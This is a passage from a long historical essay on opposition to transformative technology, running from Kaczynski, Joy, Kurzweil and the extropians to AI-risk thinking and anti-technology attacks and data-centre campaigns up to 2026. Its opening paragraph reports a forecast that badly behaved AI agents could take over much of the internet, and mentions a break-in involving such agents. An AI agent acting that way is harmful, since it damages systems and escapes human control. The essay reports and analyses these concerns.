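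Continuing to develop a technology also has victims, and they may be just as hard to foresee. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the potential damage to keep growing after that. Amodei sells AI and wants a particular law, but his forecast goes against his company's interest in moving quickly, and the July break-in had already involved the behaviour he feared on a smaller scale.

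The last drawback is that enforcers would gain considerable power. Amodei's law would let officials stop a private company from training a model or using it in its own offices. A government could abuse that power to punish a company it disliked or to keep the best systems for its army. The law would still be much closer to the regulation of aircraft and medicines, which Amodei takes as his model, than to a totalitarian state, and most people would never meet an inspector.

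Kurzweil's warning would apply if a dangerous system could one day run on equipment that millions of people own. In his 2019 paper on inventions that could destroy civilisation, Nick Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anyone about to use such an invention. He did not propose building this system now, but he thought it might be the only defence if mass destruction became easy enough. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to support limits on AI while governments need to inspect only a few data centres. They would also have to make sure that the inspectors' powers did not grow with the number of computers.

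## How the opposition changed the debate about the singularity

Much of what Kurzweil and More wrote about giving up technologies was a reply to people who had demanded it. People involved described some of these influences in print. Others are only inferred from dates or similar arguments.

### From Kaczynski to Kurzweil to Joy

The best-documented chain of influence begins with Kaczynski. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil reprinted the passage from Kaczynski's manifesto about people drifting into dependence on machines, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". He also invented a reader called Molly, who objects to having a murderer as a spokesman, and Kurzweil tells her he is glad Kaczynski is in prison.

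Joy read the passage in the preprint that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. By his account, he then handed the book to friends, let them read the passage, and watched how they reacted when they learned who had written it. Kurzweil confirmed in October 2000 that he had "played a role" in alerting Joy to the dangers. This is the best-supported step in the sequence because both men described it.

Neither of them accepted Kaczynski's conclusion. In the same article Kurzweil quoted the manifesto again, this time on how medicine depends on the rest of the technological system, and again named the author only after the passage. He agreed with Kaczynski that technology's benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, but disagreed about which are greater.

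Kaczynski's publisher later used Joy and Kurzweil to advertise him. A note in Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010) quotes them as people who had expressed regard for his writing. Joy had seen some merit in the reasoning "in this single passage", but the note presents this as praise for Kaczynski's writing in general. It also omits the sentence in which Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane.

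Joy had other sources besides Kaczynski. He had spoken at the Foresight Institute's first nanotechnology conference in October 1989, so he knew the ideas of Drexler's circle long before he read Kaczynski's manifesto. By his own account, though, he became anxious only after meeting Kurzweil.

### The newspapers and the Stanford symposium

Joy's article became news before most people could read it. On 12 March 2000 Joel Garreau reported in the Washington Post that Joy found himself agreeing, "to his horror", with a core argument of the Unabomber. The same day a subscriber posted the report to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded to discuss the singularity. Markoff (2000) explained in the next day's New York Times that the article was unusual because earlier warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while Joy was a leading figure in the computer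 industry.

The newspapers spread Joy's alarm much more effectively than his remedy, because he said little to reporters about how it would work. He told Garreau that he meant to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. But when Garreau asked how he would stop the technologies, Joy spoke briefly about Sun's efforts to be ethical and then admitted, "I'm trailing off here." He told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial research.

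Many technologists were unimpressed. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. Fehlinger (2000), who had not yet read the *Wired* article, asked in *Bill Joy*, a post to the extropians' mailing list, when Joy had acquired the stature to compare himself with Einstein. In a Wired News report that scot (2000) sent to another mailing list, Joy said the industry had shown no broad outpouring of concern and that ordinary people seemed to understand him better.

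Campaigners noticed Joy too. A group that works on farming and trade copied Markoff's report onto its website, and by August the Turning Point Project was citing Joy in its own advertisement. Neo-Luddites were now using his arguments, although he had insisted he was not a Luddite.

On 1 April 2000 Joy faced Kurzweil and Moravec at Stanford University in a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" According to the announcement forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart 2000), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised the event to discuss the books that Kurzweil and Moravec had published in 1999. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and leading extropian, had advertised it as the "Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium". Joy's article did not give rise to the symposium, but it probably enlarged the audience. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual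 Machines* gives the article as one reason why people filled both the lecture hall and an overflow room.

*Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an eyewitness account from The Integrity Papers, puts the crowd at 700 to 800. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil mocked Joy with a fake press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software, and everyone laughed. Within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that rushing ahead with everything was probably naive and some caution was wise. Joy also asked the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle whether the technology was mainly offensive or defensive, and got no clear answer.

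Moravec gave the fullest reply to Joy, transcribed in organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. Like Myhrvold, he attributed most of the worry to fear of change. He argued that the knowledge of how to make dynamite spreads from person to person, almost as if it reproduced, but that societies have learned to cope with bombers. He expected that if someone released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had worked on making it. He thought the chance of halting the technologies was "essentially zero", because even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at another's expense.

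Dynamite is a poor comparison because it cannot copy itself. Having a thousand defenders for every attacker would help only if the defenders had time to act.

Hofstadter had deliberately chosen speakers who thought machines might one day have minds, and he invited no neo-Luddites or deep ecologists. Joy had to represent the whole opposition, although he shared few of its beliefs. Nobody was there to argue, as Sessions or Mander would have, that the robots might be a disaster even if they worked perfectly.

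### The extropians organise

In May, More (2000) sent the media a response titled *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*. The institute's longer essay accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on these technologies. Joy had expected this complaint. He wrote that people kept telling him experts had already covered it all, and he asked whether any of it had reached the public.

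In June 2001 the extropians founded the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, with Vita-More as director. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) quotes a report that the coalition would take on neo-Luddites "ranging from Bill Joy to Greenpeace". The report also listed Rifkin's foundation, the Green party, and the people then protesting at a biotechnology conference in San Diego. According to Bell, the coalition's website had sections on "countering" the strategies and tactics of environmental groups. Most extropians distrusted the state and had stayed out of politics, so the coalition's founding is good evidence that the opposition had worried them.

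Hughes doubted that Pro-Act would achieve much. He thought the extropians' reputation as an "elitist, kooky cult" might put off the biotechnology and computer companies whose support they needed. Campaigns against bills on cloning or stem cells would also force libertarians to deal with political parties and with government funding of much of science. The coalition left little trace, and Extropy Institute closed in 2006.

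Joy does not seem to have changed many extropians' minds about the danger. Hughes reports that members of their mailing list usually dismissed possible catastrophes as easy to fix or as acceptable risks. In a poll of the list in early 2002, the average prediction for the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future was 2017. Finney, who was more cautious than most, rejected Joy's "fearmongering" but thought there could easily be serious problems during the transition to mature nanotechnology.

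Joy also had less influence on More's later writing than it might seem. In 2000 More revised the extropians' principles, replacing "dynamic optimism" with "practical optimism" and softening their opposition to the state. Hughes connects these changes with earlier attacks on the group's selfishness and with the arrival of less libertarian members. More's proactionary principle of 2005 was only indirectly a reply to Joy, because it came out of a conference that Extropy Institute had called to answer President George W. Bush's bioethics council.

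### What happened to Bell's article

People who looked forward to the singularity also circulated attacks on it. On 18 April 2002 the Australian writer Damien Broderick posted extracts from Bell's *Technotopia & the Death of Nature* to the extropians' list, including the lines about extropians. Kurzweil's website republished the article five weeks later. It is unknown whether Broderick's post led to the republication.

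Critics who feared the singularity at least agreed with Kurzweil that it might happen, which gave him a reason to welcome them, though he may not have had this in mind here. He wrote that at public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. Bell himself wrote that Joy's warning gave the singularity "new credence", so its opponents may have helped to spread the idea.

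A revised version of Bell's article appeared in June 2003 in The Futurist, a magazine for people interested in forecasting.

| | *Earth Island Journal*, 2002 | *The Futurist*, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What the singularity is | The point where technology and nature become one | Several definitions, with this one as the environmental view |
| Whom the extropians oppose | Greenpeace, Earth First! and the Rainforest Action Network | Unnamed "technophobes and neo-Luddites" |
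| What the public might do if it understood | Become reluctant to accept new technologies | Panic |
| Pro-Act's website | Has sections on countering environmental groups | Not mentioned |
| How nature and technology end up | "Only one winner" | "They will become one" |

The later version also adds several paragraphs about military robots and a rat steered by electrodes in its brain. It keeps the figures on mass extinction and the mistaken claim about Joy's odds. It criticizes the lack of opposing voices in the discussion, but no longer names the environmental groups.

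The new ending changes the argument, because readers who care about nature have to take sides if there can be only one winner, but can do little except prepare if nature and technology are going to merge anyway. Either Bell or his editors could have made the changes, so the changes are weak evidence that he had softened his views.

A note at the end of the 2002 version also mistakenly traces Joy's warning to a Foresight Institute conference on the singularity in May 2000, which took place two months after his article came out.

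### Kurzweil's book and the Singularity Summit

Joy influenced Kurzweil's later work. In 2000 Kurzweil referred to "GNR" as Joy's label. Five years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, he used it in the title of a central chapter, "GNR: Three Overlapping Revolutions". Another chapter, on the "promise and peril" of GNR, expands his earlier reply to Joy and discusses relinquishment at length. Kurzweil took the dangers more seriously in print than he had in 1999, but he did not change his predicted date for human-level machines.

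The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006. Its main organiser was the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. The speakers included Kurzweil, More, Drexler, Bostrom, Hofstadter and McKibben, whose talk, "Being Good Enough", drew on the argument of *Enough*. McKibben's objection would apply even if the technology were safe, and this kind of criticism had been missing in 2000. None of the other speakers is known to have changed position because of his talk.

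### Luddites, heaven and hell

By this time "Luddite" covered people who agreed on very little. Pro-Act's list put Joy, who approved of golden rice, beside Greenpeace, which campaigned against it. Hughes applied "bio-Luddite" to Leon Kass, the chairman of Bush's bioethics council, and to Francis Fukuyama, who objected mainly to changing human nature. Ten years later, Hughes more fairly called such people "bioconservative" and kept "Luddism" for Kaczynski.

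The label also made it easier to treat opposition as a state of mind. Kurzweil wrote that people who think about future technology often feel wonder, then dread, and finally realise that the only responsible course is to proceed with care. By this account, someone like Joy has stopped at the second stage. In February 2001, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that Joy was in a "permanent state of future shock". Such descriptions may fit some people, but they don't answer an argument. Joy could have replied that he had built advanced computers for 20 years before he began to fear what they might lead to.

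Garreau, who had broken the story of Joy's article, wrote a book about the dispute, *Radical Evolution* (2005). He interviewed Joy, Kurzweil and others and set out three possible futures. In "Heaven" the new technologies give people nearly everything they want, and in "Hell" they bring disaster. In "Prevail" people still choose what to develop, and technology does not determine the future.

A reviewer in The New Atlantis noted that Garreau's Hell comes about only when the technologies fail or get out of control, and objected that success could be hellish too, even if everyone got what they wanted. Mander, McKibben and deep ecologists had all made versions of this argument. Garreau's scenarios cover Joy's fears of accident and misuse, but barely address the opponents' claim that a technology can do its worst harm by working as intended.

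### Two charges of religion

Kaczynski and Zimmerman both saw the singularity as a religious idea, but Hughes, himself a transhumanist, made this criticism in the most detail. In 2002 he called the singularity a "techno-Rapture", after the belief that God will carry faithful Christians up to heaven before the end of the world. He thought the singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. It would raise up people who understood technology and probably wipe out everyone else. Moravec, then on Extropy Institute's board, had said that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

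In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) called the Singularity Institute "messianic" because a small group there hoped to build a friendly machine that would protect humanity from dangerous ones. Hughes considered this magical thinking. Many believers in the singularity angrily reject comparisons with religion. They say that they rely on evidence, that people will cause the singularity and can affect its outcome, and that nobody will be punished for unbelief. Kurzweil was more relaxed about the comparison, and his 2005 book included a joke picture of himself as a street prophet.

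The opponents faced the same charge. Myhrvold had called their predictions apocalyptic, and Hughes described Kaczynski's outlook as "apocalyptic Luddism". Hughes also noted that 22% of Americans surveyed in 2012 expected the world to end in their lifetimes, so anyone predicting a technological catastrophe had a ready audience.

We can't tell from any of this whether a forecast is true. Hughes's more useful criticism is that people who think the future is already settled have no reason to take part in politics. That applies to Kurzweil, who thought wars and depressions had not slowed the trends he measured. It applies much less to Joy, who asked people to act, or to Yudkowsky, who thought the first superhuman machine might save or destroy everyone depending on how its designers built it.

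### Whether AI safety came from the opponents

Research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, developed among transhumanists in the same years, and part of it became the field of AI safety. Hughes writes that Joy's essay led transhumanists to debate whether technologies could be given up and how else to reduce their risks. Bostrom's first major paper on human extinction followed in 2001. The debate is well documented, but Hughes gives only the order of events, which does not show that Joy's essay prompted the paper.

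There is good evidence that the concern is older. When I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, he added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge and Yudkowsky took part in an extropian debate about the singularity, preserved in a collection of posts from September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). One of its questions was whether people could understand the minds that came after them. Joy first read about Kurzweil's forecasts that autumn.

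Bostrom's circle feared catastrophe and opposed broad bans before Joy wrote his article. The clearest evidence is the Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom and several dozen others began drafting in 1998 and published in 1999. The Declaration warns that a disaster or war involving advanced technology might drive intelligent life to extinction, and that "technophobia" and unnecessary bans might prevent great benefits.

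Joy and Bostrom had also read some of the same books, so they could easily have arrived at similar fears separately. Joy cited John Leslie, who had discussed the doomsday argument, a statistical case for thinking that humanity may not last long. Bostrom wrote much of his doctoral thesis about that argument. Both men knew Drexler's work on nanotechnology.

Bostrom's 2001 paper shows how far his views were from those of the deep ecologists. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Under this definition, a permanent end to technological progress could be a catastrophe even if nobody died. One of his examples was a religious or ecological movement that took over the world and stopped such progress. Deep ecologists value rivers and species for their own sake, while the Declaration gives moral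 weight to animals and thinking machines only because they are sentient.

Yudkowsky came to the subject as an enthusiast. In November 1996, as a teenager, he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine to recommend the "far more powerful" technologies for increasing intelligence (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). By about 2000 he was afraid of nanotechnology, mainly because he expected automated factories to give one country better fighter jets and then mass-produced nuclear weapons, which could lead to war. Grey goo had little to do with his fear. He wanted to develop AI first, and thought the outlook would be much worse if nanotechnology arrived within five years and nobody had an AI program ready.

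Joy feared machines and organisms that copy themselves, and wanted to slow development down. In 2001 Yudkowsky accused him of treating a 60% risk and a 20% risk as equally disastrous. Suppose building AI quickly carries a 20% risk of extinction, and holding back raises the risk to 60% because secret groups or armies build it first. Someone who cannot tolerate any risk of extinction may reject building quickly without noticing that holding back is three times as dangerous. Yudkowsky called this "emotional intolerance" of existential risk, and demanded that anyone who wanted to slow down explain in detail how it would help.

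This was a fair demand, and Joy had not met it. But the reasoning depends entirely on the two numbers, and Yudkowsky had no reliable way to estimate either. If building AI quickly is the more dangerous choice, the same reasoning supports slowing down. Yudkowsky later came to believe that building it quickly is more dangerous, and he now campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI. He has traced his early change of mind mainly to mistakes he found in his own ideas about intelligence and morality. His remedy now resembles Joy's, but he seems to have reached it by studying how AI might go wrong rather than by being persuaded by Joy or the neo-Luddites.

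## Whether sabotage and violence follow from these views

Bill Joy and Eliezer Yudkowsky both came to believe that new technologies might kill everyone, and tried to persuade people to stop building them. A few others have turned to violence. Theodore Kaczynski's bombings are the best-known case, but since 2010 people have also targeted nanotechnology laboratories, the head of an AI company and a politician who supported a data centre.

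### The plot against IBM

On 15 April 2010, Swiss police stopped a rented car near Zurich and found 476 grams of explosives and 31 handwritten letters. In the letters, "Earth Liberation Front Switzerland" claimed responsibility for bombing IBM's nanotechnology centre at Rüschlikon, although the bombing had not yet happened. The centre was still under construction, about three kilometres from where police stopped the car, according to *Foiled attack on IBM comes to court* (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, 2011).

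Prosecutors charged two Italians and a Swiss man living in Italy with preparing arson and with importing and hiding explosives. Their trial opened in July 2011, two months after IBM opened the centre. The Associated Press (2011) reported at the time that the three had carried documents describing them as members of a movement against biotechnology and nanotechnology. The court convicted all three. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Eco-terrorists jailed for foiled IBM attack* reports sentences ranging from just over three years to three years and eight months. They had already spent 464 days in custody, so even the longest sentence would have ended by December 2013.

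### Parcel bombs in Mexico

On 8 August 2011 Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher at the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City, opened a parcel for his colleague Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist who ran the institute's technology-transfer centre. It exploded, and a piece of metal pierced Aceves López's lung. Herrera Corral escaped with burns and a burst eardrum. Police thought the bomb could have destroyed the building if all of it had gone off, according to *Armed Resistance* (Phillips 2012), a report in *Nature*.

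A group called Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, "Individuals Tending Towards Savagery") claimed the attack the next day. Police found a charred copy of a similar text in the debris, which supports the claim. No conviction for the bombing is publicly known. Physics Today's *Nanotechnologists are targets of Unabomber copycat* (2011) noted that ITS might be one person posing as a group. Its later claims are not always reliable. In 2017 ITS said it had killed a young woman, Lesvy Berlín Osorio, at Mexico's national university, but a court convicted her boyfriend.

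ITS justified attacking nanotechnology by warning of "nanocontamination" of the environment, and Gizmodo's *Terrorists attack nanotechnology labs with bombs* reports that the group also feared grey goo and "nanocyborgs". K. Eric Drexler had already dismissed grey goo. Better safety research would not have satisfied ITS, because it blamed technology and civilisation as a whole for any coming disaster. It named Kaczynski as an inspiration.

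Some of ITS's motives were not ecological. The group described itself as opposed to all forms of domination, according to Americas Quarterly's *Rogue Group Attacks Nanotechnology in Mexico*. In November 2011 it sent an incendiary device to Greenpeace Mexico, which it considered too soft. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated a nanotechnology department in Puebla, told Phillips that the bombings also had to be understood in the context of Mexico's poverty, political unrest and drug wars, which had killed about 55,000 people since 2006. Those conditions may help explain why the attacks happened in Mexico, but not why the attackers chose nanotechnology.

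### The attacks of April 2026

Soon after midnight on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but were not hurt. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that he had spoken in favour of a data centre in his district days earlier. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" but named no suspect, and no arrest has been made public since.

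The note gives no reason. Its writer might have objected to AI, to higher electricity bills or to one company's plans. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that residents who opposed the project lawfully worried specifically that it would set back a historically Black neighbourhood that had already suffered industrial pollution. Their main group condemned the shooting and denied any connection with it.

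Four days later, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb that set fire to a gate. Villalobos also alleges that, about 80 minutes later, Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found a document on him that listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors and included a part about "our impending extinction". The passages quoted in the affidavit concern the danger to humanity and do not mention wild nature, so they are closer to Joy's fears than to deep ecology.

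Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and other state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were searching for a young woman who they thought might have helped him. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026), and no verdict is publicly known. If the defence is right about his illness, the attack is poor evidence of how the same beliefs affect people who are well.

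Two days after the fire, someone shot at Altman's home from a passing car. Police arrested two people, and prosecutors said they had no evidence of a link with the first attack, according to The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026).

Prosecutors in Arizona have since accused a 23-year-old man of trying to bomb an electrical substation near a data centre in Mesa. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted on Arson and Weapons Charges in SRP Substation Bombing* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027. The substation's location doesn't establish that AI was the motive.

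### From certain catastrophe to violence

The argument that belief in catastrophe licenses violence has four steps:

1. A technology will almost certainly kill everyone, or destroy most of living nature.
2. Laws, protest and persuasion cannot stop it in time.
3. An attack would make the catastrophe less likely.
4. It is right to harm a few people to save everyone else.

The expected-value rule makes violence look easier to justify than it is. With 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average, so someone who followed the rule mechanically might conclude that a murder with that effect was justified.

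But nobody can measure so small an effect, or even know whether an attack would reduce the risk or increase it. An attack might make developers more secretive, and governments might stop listening to critics. Someone on the other side who shared Max More's view of ageing, but not his respect for the law, could also use the same arithmetic to justify attacking regulators who delayed a cure.

Many opponents of these technologies reject the fourth step on principle. Arne Naess wrote about Gandhi's ethics and took non-violence seriously as a method. In 1970, police carried him away from a protest against the damming of a Norwegian waterfall. He was willing to break the law but not to hurt anyone. The neo-Luddites who met in Barnesville also rejected violence. The campaign group PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov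 cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. Moreno-Gama had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier, but that does not show that the group encouraged him.

Yudkowsky is a harder case because he accepts a version of the first step. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he argued that governments should agree to stop the most advanced AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. He was proposing that states enforce a public rule that developers could obey, though some readers took this as support for violence. A private attacker, by contrast, makes up the rule and chooses the victims. Yudkowsky opposes private violence but not all use of force, since he accepts that people might die under his proposal.

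Predictions that nobody can stop AI make the second step more persuasive. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs 2026) reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is plausible, since someone who thinks lawful methods are useless has lost a practical reason to keep to them. But Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec were calling AI practically unstoppable by 2000, and no wave of attacks followed. Showing that such predictions contributed to an attack would require evidence about what the attackers had read and believed.

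The evidence from Mexico counts against the third step. According to Méndez Rojas, the number of students in nanotechnology programmes rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012. It might have risen faster without the bombs, but the field clearly survived them. The attackers did make life worse for the people who worked in the field. Aceves still had metal near his heart, Herrera had left his post, and Méndez Rojas's university introduced 15-minute identity checks for visitors.

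Silvia Ribeiro of the ETC Group told Phillips that the attacks helped the technology they targeted by reducing the debate to "Do you want nanotech or the bomb?" She also denied any link with ITS. Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a biotechnologist whose laboratory was set on fire in September 2011, did not blame the ETC Group for the fire but worried that its warnings spread fear that extremists could use. Campaigners are responsible for the accuracy of their warnings, but not for every crime by someone who shares their fears. If they were, nobody could safely warn about a serious danger.

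### Damage to property and harm to people

Radical environmentalists have argued since the 1980s about whether sabotage counts as violence. Some members of Earth First!, an American group founded in 1980, disabled logging equipment and put metal spikes in trees to deter loggers. Supporters saw this as defending living things against machines. In 1987 a saw at a California mill hit a spike, and the broken blade badly injured a worker, George Alexander. Nobody established who had placed the spike. In 1990 Judi Bari, who wanted loggers as allies, led Earth First! members in northern California in renouncing the tactic.

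The Earth Liberation Front, whose name the Swiss plotters used, began in Britain in 1992. Its guidelines told members to cause economic damage but take every precaution against harming people or animals. In 2001 members burned down a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because they believed a scientist there was genetically engineering poplars. The fire hurt nobody but destroyed endangered plants that other researchers were raising. Arsonists cannot be certain that a building is empty or that the fire will stay inside it, so even people who accept damage to property have a reason to reject arson.

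Activists who pulled up engineered crops took much smaller risks. In July 1999, 28 Greenpeace volunteers openly destroyed part of a trial field of maize in Norfolk, England, and waited for the police. They argued in court that they were protecting neighbouring land from pollen, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage in 2000. Repeated crop destruction made field trials in Europe more expensive and led some researchers to abandon them.

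ITS broke with this tradition by addressing bombs to named scientists. Until then, radical environmentalists had mostly kept to non-violent protest and property damage, the sociologist Richard Widick told *Nature*. Lawyers in the case over the attack on Altman are now arguing about the same distinction between damaging property and harming people. Moreno-Gama's defender called the attack "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), while prosecutors say he meant to kill.

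### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

In his book *Stop the Machines*, summarised in an article of the same name (Lubrano, 2025), the terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano compares three groups of violent opponents of technology. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a tool that elites use to build a "prison-society". They usually attack laboratories, companies and infrastructure, and tend to avoid killing. Eco-extremists, such as ITS, claim to act for wild nature and favour indiscriminate violence. Eco-fascists believe that technology cuts a race off from its land.

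Lubrano finds four things that these groups have in common:

- They see technology as a single "megamachine" that people must dismantle completely.
- They want to protect what they consider natural or human.
- They expect an apocalypse, which makes violence seem urgent and legitimate.
- They act alone or in small cells and try to hasten the collapse.

This comparison shows what violent groups share, but not how many people hold the same beliefs peacefully. Jerry Mander thought of technology as a connected web, deep ecologists want to protect nature, and Kirkpatrick Sale expected civilisation to collapse, though he only bet on it. Only the last item on the list, trying to bring about the collapse, clearly separates the attackers from these writers.

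The category may also be too wide. One of Lubrano's examples is the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, in which a gunman killed 23 people. He wrote about the environment, but he chose his victims because he hated Hispanic immigrants. Including attacks like his gives a higher count of anti-technology violence than including only those motivated mainly by opposition to technology.

Lubrano considers these extremists a fringe movement and thinks ordinary policing and intelligence work should be enough to contain them. He warns that treating them as a grave threat to society could confirm their beliefs. He also recommends regulating exploitative uses of technology.

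### Who counts as an extremist

Officials have applied such labels too broadly before. In 2005 a senior FBI official told the US Senate that environmental and animal-rights extremists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat, although the bureau had not linked them to any killings there. British police kept information on John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner with no criminal record, in a "domestic extremism" database because he had attended protests at an arms factory. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that this violated his right to privacy.

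Opponents of data centres could face the same treatment. IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot* quotes Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, as saying that data centres increasingly attract extremists with anti-technology, anti-government or environmental views. It adds that most critics are not extremists. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes officials receiving threats and police arresting residents at public meetings. Treating an arrest for refusing to leave a meeting as a sign of extremism, alongside a threat to kill a councillor, exaggerates the danger.

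Fox LA reported that federal authorities were calling the attack on Altman domestic terrorism, but the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco had said only that they would treat it as terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the attacker meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

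Anti-Tech Resistance, the group founded in Rennes, is a hard case for any definition because it wants the technological system to collapse but is not known for attacking people. Lubrano's definition requires the pursuit of violent eradication, so it would not cover the group based on its known conduct. A definition based on beliefs alone would cover it, but could also cover someone who had read Mander and spoke against a data centre at a town meeting.

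## How much of today's opposition to AI comes from this movement

The people who oppose AI today include homeowners, trade unionists, students and AI researchers, and many of them make points that deep ecologists or neo-Luddites made in the 1990s. Someone who makes such a point against a data centre at a town meeting may never have heard of Jerry Mander. Today's opponents may have learned these points from the older movement or arrived at them separately, as Joy and Bostrom probably did with their fears of extinction.

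### A test for descent

Shared members, parent organisations and funders are the best evidence that a present-day group is linked to the older movement, because they rarely come about by chance. A shared book is good evidence if people in the group say it influenced them. A shared argument is weak evidence by itself, since a farmer who has never read Langdon Winner can work out that a large company might drain the local wells. A shared name is weaker still, because anyone can call themselves a Luddite.

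A group counts as a descendant here if it makes one of the older movement's main arguments and also shares people, organisations, money or texts with it. If it shares only arguments, it merely resembles the older movement.

### Data centres

Campaigns against data centres are by far the largest part of today's opposition to AI. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Many of the measures are narrow. Some apply only to centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 American homes use, and some last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, bans for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day,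 according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

New York was the first state to impose a statewide pause on new data centres. In early June its legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July that stops new centres of more than 50 megawatts for up to a year while state agencies study their effects. BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) explains that the bill would also permanently require data centres to pay their own electricity and water rates, get 90% of their energy from renewable sources by 2040, and pay for local benefits such as heat pumps. Hochul made her moratorium a key part of her re-election campaign, but as of 23 November she had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that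 would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and she has until the end of the year to decide.

Rules for how data centres should buy power in 2040 make sense only if the state expects to have data centres then. In BTPM's *Hochul* (2026), Jon Rivera, one of the legislators behind the bill, says New Yorkers need time "to examine the facts". Cheryl Cortes, who lives near a proposed site, worries that very low-frequency sound will keep people awake. Neither argues, as Mander did, that society would be better off without computers.

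Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the campaign against data centres largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It places these groups in a much older struggle over who has to live beside polluting industry. Memphis cannot be the only origin, because homeowners in northern Virginia were fighting data centres before xAI arrived in Memphis in 2024. But neither campaign began with the neo-Luddites or deep ecologists. The deep ecologist George Sessions thought the environmental justice movement was drawing environmentalists away from protecting wild nature.

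The older movement has supplied some allies and advice to opponents of data centres, but it did not start the local campaigns. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. Friends of the Earth had also campaigned on nanomaterials and synthetic biology. The writer Katie Singer has recommended that towns considering a data centre follow Mander's advice on judging technologies.

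### Workers, artists and students

Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) presents the original Luddites as rebels against factory owners rather than machines. In 1963, long before anyone called themselves a neo-Luddite, the British historian E. P. Thompson had also treated them as part of the labour movement. Kirkpatrick Sale, by contrast, used the same history to condemn industrial civilisation as a whole.

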